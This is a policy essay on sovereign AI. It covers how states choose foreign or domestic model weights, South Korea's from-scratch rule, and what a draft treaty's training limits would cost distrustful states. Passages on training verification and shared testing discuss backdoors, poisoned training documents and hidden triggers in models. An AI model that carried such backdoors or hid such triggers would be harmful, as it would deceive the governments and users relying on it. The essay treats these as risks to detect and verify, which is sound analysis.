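Ukraine is at war and so has more reason than most countries to worry about sabotage, but it has chosen American weights for its national language model. In December 2025 its digital ministry and the telecoms company Kyivstar selected Google's Gemma as the base. They wanted a model that handled Ukrainian well and could eventually run on the country's own infrastructure, with public services and businesses among the main users. CNAS also counts a Ukrainian defence data platform among the projects of early 2026, but the platform is a collection of data, not a model.

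Ukraine's choice of Gemma shows that a threatened country can accept an ally's weights for sensitive national purposes, though Ukraine may not trust them completely. A country with limited money and computing power may have no realistic alternative, and a model for public offices does not have to meet the same standards as one that helps choose targets.

Russian companies have released models built on Chinese weights and at least one described as trained from scratch. Sberbank said it trained GigaChat Ultra, released in late 2025, from scratch, although the design closely follows DeepSeek's V3. Yandex, the country's largest internet company, disclosed in February 2025 that it had trained YandexGPT 5 Pro starting from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The bank T-Bank has also released models built on Qwen. An American export restriction could not have stopped any of these companies from downloading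 Qwen, and Qwen's licence allowed them to modify it.

Russia's new law therefore describes an existing division. GigaChat Ultra might qualify as "sovereign", while a model built on Qwen could at best be "national". Russian officials have given both security and cultural reasons for wanting sovereign models, and Putin has linked domestic models to defence. But the known uses of these models are in banking, search, office work and public services. Public statements do not show which models the Russian armed forces run, or whether they would refuse one built on Qwen.

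### South Korea's from-scratch rule

South Korea has tried harder than other countries to set a pass-or-fail test for a model's independence. Its science ministry eliminated Naver Cloud for reusing encoder weights, which showed how hard it is to decide which parts of a modern model must be original and how to check that they are.

Naver had trained the language part of its model itself, but comparing its image encoder with Qwen's was enough to show that the encoder reused Qwen's weights. Naver argued that using a proven outside component was a normal engineering choice and that its core technology was its own.

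Another team, Upstage, faced a similar accusation at the start of January, when the head of a rival Korean company claimed that its Solar Open 100B derived from a Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. He pointed to a close match between the two models' normalisation weights, a small group of numbers that keep signals inside a network at a manageable size. Upstage opened its training records to outside inspection the next day. The match was weak evidence of copying, because developers usually start all these numbers at one and training changes them only a little, so unrelated models look alike on this measure. The accuser apologised.

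The two cases show which violations of a from-scratch rule checks can detect. Comparing weights directly reveals copying if the developer left the copied weights unchanged. Versions of a model saved at different points in training are good evidence that the developer trained it, because a buyer of foreign open weights rarely has them. Neither check would reveal that a team had trained on text written by a foreign model. Using a published design does not break the rule in the way that using another model's weights does, and this distinction matters because most competitors use ideas from Chinese and American papers.

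SK Telecom's A.X K1, one of the programme's models, shows how much work it takes to meet the rule. It has 519 billion weights and uses 33 billion of them for each token. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a consortium led by the company pretrained it for about 73 days on a cluster that grew from 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia chips, using roughly 10 trillion tokens. AI models had written some of that text. SK Telecom bought or rented the chips itself, and government grants supported the project. Anyone can now download the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence.

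The technical report for A.X K1 describes the project's aims as reducing reliance on "foreign proprietary models" and serving Korean industry, government and universities. It is a civilian project with some security benefits. The fear of losing access has become more prominent since the June 2026 export order, but the competition began well before then, so the order cannot explain the original rule.

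South Korea's armed forces may not apply the science ministry's standard. Naver Cloud set up its defence unit after failing the ministry's test, and now offers the forces a complete domestic platform. If they accept it, a company's nationality and its ability to run the whole system may matter more to them than whether every component is original. South Korea is therefore good evidence that a government will pay for pretraining, but weaker evidence that its armed forces would insist on it.

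### The Sovereign AI Index

Seven countries are too few to show what states usually do. The Center for a New American Security's April 2026 count of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China is broader, covering 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions. Of the 40 language model projects that disclosed their methods, 17 trained models entirely from scratch and 23 used existing weights for at least some of their work.

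Most of those existing weights were American. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts 36 uses of base models across the 23 projects that built on existing weights, because some projects used several. Llama accounts for 14, the Mistral family for seven, Gemma for six, Qwen for five, and Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, for three. Llama is the base for Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, Greece's Krikri and Taiwan's TAIDE, among others.

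Chinese weights are less common but have spread quickly. Only one project in the index, Singapore's SEA-LION, used Qwen before 2025. Four more followed in 2025, one each quarter: two in Thailand, one in Uganda and one in the United Arab Emirates. The Emirati model, K2-Think, appeared months after the country announced a huge data centre project with American companies. Close partnership with the United States has evidently not made these governments refuse Chinese weights, at least for civilian projects.

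To enter the index, a project has to meet three conditions, which CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), a note on its methods, sets out:

- A government must support the project materially, with both a document such as a contract or official strategy and a real contribution such as money or computing time.
- The project must aim to advance national security, the economy, or the country's language and culture.
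- It must involve a substantial investment. Where the budget is public, the government's share must be at least $250,000 for a model or data project and $2 million for infrastructure. Where it is not, the researchers judge the project by its scale and by how public resources reach it.

The project must also have begun, or received new AI investment, since December 2022. The researchers exclude weakly sourced projects and accept that they may miss programmes that governments have not announced or have described only in languages that are hard to translate.

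These rules suit a study of national ambition better than a study of military trust. The index counts a culture ministry's project to preserve a language the same as an intelligence service's project. It leaves out contracts that mainly buy ready-made commercial AI, even if the seller has fine-tuned it, unless they add to the country's own capability, so an armed force that responds to distrust by buying from a trusted company may not appear. This makes training look more common among governments than it is, and buying less common.

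CNAS also applies the label "trained from scratch" broadly, to any project that trains new base weights, wherever the training text came from. A.X K1 has the label despite its use of synthetic text, and a model trained largely on answers from another company's model would also qualify.

By June 2026 the index had grown to 184 projects in 67 countries, and training from scratch was becoming more popular. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that the number of models trained from scratch has roughly doubled every year. It puts them at about 40 percent of all model projects, but the index's totals give a third (21 of about 63). The difference may come from how the paper counts projects that both train from scratch and adapt existing models, or that do not disclose their methods.

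CNAS says that countries train their own models because they worry about losing access to foreign providers. That worry is more about supplier leverage than hidden behaviour. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June cannot have caused much of the increase, because it came in the last weeks of the period. A shrinking supply of open weights may matter more in future. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said in spring 2026 that its new Muse Spark model was not yet suitable for open release, which leaves it unclear what will replace Llama for the many projects built on it.

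None of the from-scratch models is near the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. They can still be useful for narrow tasks. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents, and it outperformed Meta's Llama Scout. A ministry might need something similar, so this is one of the better examples of a weaker domestic model replacing a foreign one without losing quality. But the example is civilian, and CNAS's published totals do not show how many from-scratch projects serve armed forces.

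### What procurement records leave out

Most public evidence about military AI comes from tenders, contracts and research papers. A tender shows what an organisation wanted when it wrote the notice, but not whether a supplier delivered the system, whether it worked, or whether anyone still uses it. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) uses thousands of Chinese military requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 as evidence of priorities and ambitions. The House committees cite the notice for a cyber range running DeepSeek, but don't identify a live operation in which the military used the model.

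The numbers are also hard to interpret. The Chinese procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, according to Cheung and Lau, so a few dozen mentions of DeepSeek are a tiny part of the total. They could reflect a limited trial or a small visible part of much wider use. Reuters could not verify all the tenders that the Jamestown Foundation had seen. DeepSeek's lead over Qwen in one year's tenders might mean that the army trusted it more, or only that officials named the model getting the most attention. A search for either name would also miss notices that asked only for a "domestic large model".

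Classified systems are the larger gap. Armed forces do not publish their most sensitive purchases, and provenance should matter most for those systems. The missing cases could reveal either more or less reliance on foreign models than the public record shows. A military that publicly favours domestic models might run a rival's model on a secret network to study it, as section 1532 allows the Pentagon to do with a waiver. A ministry that openly buys foreign models for office work might have a small, secret model of its own for intelligence. A model with a few billion weights would be easier to hide than a leading model, which needs a data centre that outsiders would probably notice.

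Researchers also can't learn much about refusals from purchase records. A ministry that tests a foreign model, rejects it and carries on without one may leave no contract or project for an index to count. To learn how often distrust deprives armed forces of AI, researchers would need internal security decisions, including officials' reasons and the alternatives they considered. A few governments publish the general rule, as the United States has done for DeepSeek, but they seldom publish individual decisions.

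## What a limit on training would cost a state that distrusts foreign weights

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent superintelligence. The treaty would limit training, and simple arithmetic is enough to work out what a state could still train under it.

### The terms of the draft agreement

The draft measures a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. It bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires advance approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs need no approval. Post-training has a separate ceiling of 10²³ FLOP. The draft uses that term more broadly than developers do: it covers any further training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect.

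People could keep using existing models of any size. By mid-2025 there were 50 to 100 models above the 10²⁴ limit, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody could stop people from using those with public weights. They think governments could still prevent large modifications, which is the purpose of the post-training ceiling.

To get approval for a training run, a state would have to show an international technical body all the training code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would then both have to agree in writing. Nobody could take data away from the site, but the technical body could ask for copies of the model, including the finished one, and it would share information about the run with the American and Chinese governments. A ministry that wants its own model because it distrusts one of those governments could still have one trained domestically, but could not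 keep it secret from that government.

Large models would also become harder to run in secret. Any connected group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take up about 1,400 gigabytes even when compressed to four bits each, more than the 1,280 gigabytes of memory in 16 H100s. A ministry running the model on a closed network would therefore have to declare the site and admit foreign inspectors. A model with 70 billion weights would need far less hardware and could stay hidden.

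### What fits under the limits

By a common rule of thumb, a training run takes six FLOP per active weight per training token. Active weights are the ones a model uses to process a given token, and in many large models they are a small share of the total. About two of the six operations (a multiplication and an addition) are used to make a prediction, and about four to work out how to adjust the weights.

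The rule agrees well with the only detailed compute figure that a national model's developers have published. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on the first version of the Swiss model, estimates that training the 70-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Under the 10²⁴ limit, a model with 10 billion active weights could train on about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than Apertus did. A model with 70 billion active weights could train on only about 2.4 trillion. A state could still train a small model thoroughly, but it could not train a large one on enough text to make good use of its size.

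The post-training ceiling would let a ministry train Moonshot's Kimi K2, which has about 32 billion active weights, on about 0.5 trillion more tokens. If the ministry stayed below 10²² FLOP, it could use about 52 billion tokens, equivalent to several hundred thousand books, without telling anyone. That is enough to fine-tune a model on a large collection of classified documents, but far too little to replace what the model learned in pretraining, which the strictest critics of foreign weights want to do.

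The ceiling also affects countries that want to improve their own models. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Swiss team added image and audio understanding to both sizes of Apertus by continuing their pretraining. The table compares that work, the original Apertus runs and South Korea's A.X K1 with the draft's limits. The FLOP figures come from the rule of thumb, except the one for the original 70-billion-weight model, which is the Swiss estimate.

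| Training run | Active weights | Tokens | FLOP | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, smaller model | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 0.72 × 10²⁴ | 72% |
| A.X K1 | 33 billion | 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 200% |
| Apertus, larger model | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 670% |
| Apertus 1.5, added to the smaller model | 8 billion | 4 trillion | 0.19 × 10²⁴ | 190% of the post-training ceiling |
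| Apertus 1.5, added to the larger model | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 0.84 × 10²⁴ | 840% of the post-training ceiling |

If the agreement had taken effect after the first Apertus release, both upgrades would have broken it. Oddly, the draft's two limits would have let the Swiss ask for approval to train a new 8-billion-weight model on all 19 trillion tokens, which would take about 0.91 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but not add the last 4 trillion tokens to the model they already had.

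Well-known open-weight models also exceed the limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. A state that rejected all three would not be allowed to train a replacement with as much compute.

The draft limit would stop training programmes that many middle-sized countries could afford, as well as those of the richest companies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. The larger Apertus model took about 6 million chip-hours, which would cost $12 million at an assumed two dollars an hour. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, put the most expensive run of 2025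 at about $480 million and project $6.6 billion for 2028, though they warn that such figures are unreliable.

### A simple model of the loss

The following model is illustrative. It scores each AI model by its value to a state's armed forces, and gives the state's loss from the agreement as

loss = *U* − max(*H*, *C*, *t* × *F*)

where

- *U* is the value of the model the state would otherwise train;
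- *H* is the value of the model it already has at home;
- *C* is the value of the best model it may still train under the agreement;
- *F* is the value of the best foreign public model to a user who trusts it fully;
- *t* is the share of that value left after distrust, from 0 to 1.

The state uses whichever of the three available models is worth most to it. Suppose *U* is 100, *H* is 0, *C* is 60 and *F* is 90. If the state trusts the foreign model completely, *t* is 1 and the loss is 10. If it trusts the model only for work worth half its full value, *t* is 0.5 and the foreign model is worth 45, so the state uses its own small model, worth 60, and loses 40.

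In this example, a trusting state loses little from the agreement, and a distrustful one loses four times as much. Once *t* falls below two-thirds, the state uses its small domestic model instead of the foreign one, so greater distrust doesn't increase its loss. Distrust can therefore add at most 30 to the loss, the difference between *F* and *C*.

The numbers are invented, and a single value of *t* doesn't show how trust varies between jobs. A ministry might trust Kimi fully to summarise supply reports and not at all to investigate Chinese hacking. It could use the foreign model for the first job and its own for the second, which would make its loss smaller than the formula suggests. The loss would be larger than the formula suggests if the small domestic model is useless for the jobs where trust matters, such as finding flaws in software. *C* is then close to zero for those jobs, and the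 state could lose nearly everything the foreign model offers because of distrust.

### Which states would lose most

The table applies the model to four kinds of state, with *C* at 60 and *F* at 90 throughout. Where the formula gives a negative number, the loss is zero, because the state would have preferred the foreign model anyway.

| State | *U* | *H* | Loss with full trust | Loss with half trust |
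|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States or China | 100 | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| Could train near the frontier and has a fairly good model | 100 | 75 | 10 | 25 |
| Could train near the frontier but has no model yet | 100 | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| Could not train beyond the limit anyway | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Distrust of foreign weights would make no difference to the United States or China at first, because both would keep strong models of their own. The Pentagon does not need Kimi, and the Chinese army no longer needs Llama. *H* counts only what a government can use, so a dispute like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic could lower it, but other American companies could fill the gap.

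The United States and China would worry more about each other's compliance. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, an essay for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, the security researcher Muhammad Amir asks whether Washington would accept a freeze if it could not confirm that Beijing was observing it, or whether Beijing would pause while American firms were ahead. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes an American lead of about seven months. A freeze would make that lead last unless the agreement let China catch up. This could be a strong reason for China to refuse, and training a model at home would not remove it.

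The objection is strongest for countries that could train well beyond the limit but have not yet done so. South Korea and France are less exposed than they might seem, because they would keep A.X K1 and Mistral's models. How much they would lose depends on how good those models are for military work when the agreement takes effect. A country that planned to start training next year would lose more than one that finished last year, even if both had the same budget and distrusted foreign weights equally.

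These countries would also lose less if their own programmes would have fallen far behind. Abecassis and colleagues argue that hardly any country outside the United States and China could sustain a frontier programme alone. If they are right, *U* for such a country might be 80 instead of 100, and the half-trusting state with no model would lose 20 instead of 40.

The table shows no loss for states that could never train beyond the limit, but the formula leaves out the better foreign models they would otherwise have downloaded later. Distrust reduces this loss. Suppose next year's best public model would be worth 110 to a user who trusted it, and the present one is worth 90. A trusting state that has to keep using the present model loses 20. A half-trusting state would value next year's model at only 55, less than its own small model, so it loses nothing.

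The objection is therefore weakest for the United States and China, whose restraint matters most, and strongest for the countries that come next. Those countries still matter because, if only the United States and China stopped, Scher and colleagues expect the next closest developer to catch up, probably within a couple of years. They think most other states would join once those states understood the danger, and suggest offering them security and access to AI infrastructure, with sanctions as a last resort. Infrastructure would help a state run models, but it would not supply one that a distrustful ministry was willing to use.

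### How the loss changes over time

Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. Without one, the model a state could train would improve every year. Suppose *U* rises by 20 points a year while everything else stays fixed. After three years, the trusting state's loss grows from 10 to 70 and the half-trusting state's from 40 to 100. Distrust adds the same 30 points each time, which is three-quarters of the half-trusting state's loss at the start but less than a third after three years. In a long halt, most of the loss comes from giving up progress, which even a state that fully trusts foreign weights would have to do.

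The argument that a state gives up little by limiting training is weakest over long periods, whatever the state thinks of foreign models. Public models can replace what it would train this year, but not what it would have trained in 2036.

The small models a state may still train might become more capable over time because, as Finke points out, developers can improve AI with better data and algorithms even when computing is limited. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. If that holds, after two years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP now, which is more than the larger Apertus model used. A distrustful state could then train its own equivalent of many existing open-weight models without breaking the limit.

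To prevent this, the draft would restrict research into better algorithms and allow approved runs to use only listed techniques. The distrustful state would be left with a weak model unless the restrictions failed, in which case it would lose less but also get less of the protection against superintelligence that it joined the agreement for. Progress made before the agreement takes effect would help the state without breaking any rule. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute imagined a delay of one to two years and expected models trained at the limit to improve during that time.

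An armed force also judges its AI against its rivals'. A frozen model is less of a handicap if nobody else's is improving either. A halt could help a country that was falling behind, because it stops the leaders from moving further ahead. But a country that expected to catch up would be stuck where it is. Its distrust of foreign weights would also be a greater handicap if its likely opponent had a trusted large model that it could use for everything.

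A time limit would reduce the loss. Finke recommends a fixed first period, during which a new organisation would work out when AI development could safely resume. Signatories could also leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, a period Finke chose because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. A country with an experienced team and enough chips might start training soon after leaving, so the right to withdraw would be more useful to South Korea than to a country that had never trained a large model. This flexibility would also make everyone less confident that the halt would last, and Finke warns that developers could spend the final months preparing to expand.

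### Fully open models

A state can reduce its loss by finding a foreign model it trusts more or getting permission to train a better model of its own. A fully open model is the simplest option because several already exist. Besides OLMo and Apertus, Zingg and colleagues list Japan's LLM-jp and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, though Nvidia could not release some of the training data.

If the best fully open model is worth 70 to a ministry that trusts it completely, the ministry's loss falls from 40 to 30. The gain is small because fully open models are weaker than the best open-weight ones, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* quotes a member of the Swiss team explaining that Apertus was never meant to rival ChatGPT.

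Part of the weakness comes from openness. Zingg and colleagues explain that good proprietary data improves a model, but that its owners are unlikely to let a developer publish it. Publishing the data also helps copyright holders find their work and sue, which has already led some developers to release less. A government could pay for better data or protect developers from lawsuits, but the agreement would still limit how much a model could learn from the data.

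The limit would also stop these models from improving much. CSCS (2026), the Swiss supercomputing centre that trained Apertus, announced plans for regular updates, and the official roadmap includes version 2.0 in 2027. The draft would ban another training run as large as the one that produced the original 70-billion-parameter model.

A ministry also could not easily check the developer's account of the training. The Swiss team publishes saved versions of Apertus from different stages of training, so an outsider could start from one, repeat the next stretch and see whether the result was close to the following version. Under the draft, this would count as post-training, and one run at the 10²³ ceiling would repeat only about 1.5 percent of the larger model's training. The draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, and negotiators could extend these to provenance checks.

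### A training run that several states witness

States could instead watch a model being trained. If South Korean, French and Japanese officials all had reliable records of the same training run, they would not need to take the developer's word for what went into the model.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that keeps records of a training run. Each time the training program updates the weights, the software takes a compact fingerprint of the weights and the data used. It links each record to the one before, so that nobody can alter an earlier record without breaking the chain. At random points it also repeats an update and checks that the result matches. An outsider can later use the records to check that a particular text was in the training data or, if the model is fully open, that it was left out.

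Random checks are good at catching repeated cheating. If the software repeats 1 percent of updates, it has about a 95 percent chance of repeating at least one false update when a developer falsifies 300 of them, but only about a 10 percent chance when the developer falsifies ten. The fingerprints provide a second check, because a false update must either change many weights, which makes it easier to catch, or show up in the fingerprint.

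Liu and Sharma tested the method on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest, it made training at most 19 percent slower and used at most 11 percent more memory. That overhead would be acceptable for a national programme, but the method was not tested on anything near the size of A.X K1, which has more than 250 times as many weights as the largest model tested. The practical version also relies on a protected program that runs on the developer's own machines. It is based on the assumption that the developer cannot copy or forge this program, which is a bold assumption if an intelligence service is helping the developer.

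Zingg and colleagues report that zero-knowledge proofs, which would confirm that a developer followed the published process without revealing any secrets, require too much computation for large models. Developers can also train inside protected hardware that signs a record of what it ran, but users then have to trust the chip manufacturer, often an American company. *OVIG* (2026), a paper on checking outsourced training, notes that such hardware can still be attacked through the chip's design or the machine that hosts it.

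The most conventional way to verify a training run is to repeat parts of it somewhere else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a data centre that all the parties trust, where inspectors would receive the complete record of a run and repeat selected parts of it. This would let them check almost everything about the run, including its data and design. The states would first have to agree on who builds the data centre and supplies its chips.

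Even a perfect training record would only prove which data a developer used. Witnesses could rule out secret changes by the developer, but 250 poisoned documents among billions would look like ordinary training text in the record.

Witnessing also cannot make Kimi K3 more trustworthy, because its training run has already finished. Any new model would have to stay within the 10²⁴ limit, and a distrustful state could afford to train a model that size itself. Witnessing would help most if the states held a large joint run before the agreement took effect, or if the agreement made an exception for one. A joint run before the deadline would give them a trusted model to keep, but it might also encourage every other developer to rush.

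### Joint pretraining by middle powers

Abecassis and colleagues propose that countries with some AI capability, but not enough to compete alone, should build frontier models together. They compare this with buying closed models, adopting open-weight ones and running separate national programmes. They argue that only a partnership could match the leaders and protect its members' sovereignty at a price they could afford.

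By one count, the G7 countries other than the United States had about 79,000 H100-equivalents of AI computing in October 2025, against 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. If the six countries used all of theirs at 40 percent of its maximum speed, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about nine hours and about 2.4 × 10²⁶ in 90 days, more than 30 times what the larger Apertus model took. This is an upper bound for the hardware counted, since those chips are already used for other work, but a partnership could clearly train something much larger than any of the national models described here.

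Members would have more reason to trust a model that their own engineers had helped to train. Each would still need to trust the others' staff, since a disloyal engineer from one country could harm them all. The project would also need rules on who may use the model for military purposes and what happens to a member that leaves. Britain's exclusion from Galileo's secure signal shows why a country might want its own copy of the weights from the start.

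Large international projects are often slow, so Abecassis and colleagues want a few central facilities and leaders who can act without waiting for every government to agree. They hope to attract researchers with good salaries and a responsible goal, and point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The partnership would still depend on American companies for most of its chips and would have to keep spending to stay near the frontier.

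Under the draft agreement, pooling money and chips would achieve almost nothing, because one country can already afford the largest legal run. As with witnessing, a partnership would have to finish its model before the agreement or get an exception to the limit. If an exception were possible, it would be easier to grant to a joint project, because inspectors would have to watch one large run instead of ten, and ten countries would have a model they had all helped to make.

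### Shared testing

States could also test existing models together, as Britain and the United States did with Kimi K3. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the joint assessment appeared only a week after Moonshot announced the model. It measured hacking ability rather than whether anyone had planted hidden behaviour, but two governments can evidently examine a large foreign model together quickly.

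In the example, testing would reduce the loss only if it increased trust considerably. Raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.6 would make the foreign model worth 54, still less than the domestic one, so the loss would stay at 40. Raising it to 0.8 would make the foreign model worth 72 and reduce the loss to 28. Existing methods for finding backdoors may not justify that much extra confidence in a very large model, though tests for slant could justify more.

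A halt would make testing easier in one respect. New models now appear so often that testers have little time to study each one. If nobody could train a larger model, laboratories in several countries could spend years studying the same few sets of weights. They could also publish their methods with less fear of helping a dishonest developer, who could not change the copies that ministries had already downloaded. The draft's restrictions on AI research would need to allow this work.

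Governments may not want to share everything they find. A state that discovers a trigger in a rival's model could keep the discovery for its own use instead of warning its partners. China and the United States might each refuse to let foreign governments test their models alongside people who know how the developers trained them. Partners would also have to agree on how many errors are acceptable.

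### An allowance for national runs

The most direct solution is to let a state train a larger model under supervision. The draft allows exceptions above 10²⁴ FLOP for activities that its technical body considers safe, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A general-purpose model for an army is not among the examples, and either the United States or China could veto it.

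An allowance could be limited to recreating what is already public. A state might be allowed one run of up to 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for another model like the larger Apertus, if it used only approved techniques and stopped when the model matched existing open-weight ones. If this raised *C* from 60 to 85, the half-trusting state's loss would fall from 40 to 15. The world's most capable models would be no better than before, but more countries would know how to make them.

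That last effect is a serious objection, because a country that had just completed a large run would have the staff, software and data to attempt a larger one if the agreement collapsed. Other countries would ask for the same treatment, and dozens already support their own AI projects. Inspectors would also have to judge a model's abilities during training, which nobody can do reliably. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute set the limit low because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous system would need, and each allowance would reduce that safety margin.

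The state might also dislike the conditions for approval, which would let the technical body see the training data and ask for the finished weights. A ministry could protect its secrets by pretraining on public text under inspection and adding classified documents later, in a run below 10²² FLOP that needs no approval. For a model with 70 billion active weights, that run could cover about 24 billion tokens. The technical body might still have a copy of the original model, and a hostile government that obtained the copy could use it to practise attacks.

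A higher limit for everyone would make most exceptions unnecessary. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) proposes binding rules only for models that used at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP in training and have also shown exceptional abilities. A.X K1 could have used 50 times as much training compute and only just reached the lower figure. Distrustful states could then train almost any model they could afford, so their objection to restraint would largely disappear. But the rules would apply to very few models, and they would be unacceptable to anyone who fears that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP could soon produce a dangerous system.

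Stauffacher also argues that most countries will reject binding rules if those who already have the technology seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them". Stauffacher's proposal follows Article IV of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised countries access to peaceful nuclear technology while they accepted limits on weapons. Stauffacher warns that many developing countries think the nuclear powers did not keep their side of that bargain, and wants real, funded access to AI from the start. This access would include help with adapting open models, shared regional computing and support for fully open models such as Apertus.

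These offers are meant mainly for development, where an agriculture ministry may be happy to adapt Qwen or Llama. A military that refuses to build on either model would gain little from help adapting them. For its government to sign, the agreement would need to include either a model whose training the government could trace or permission to train one.
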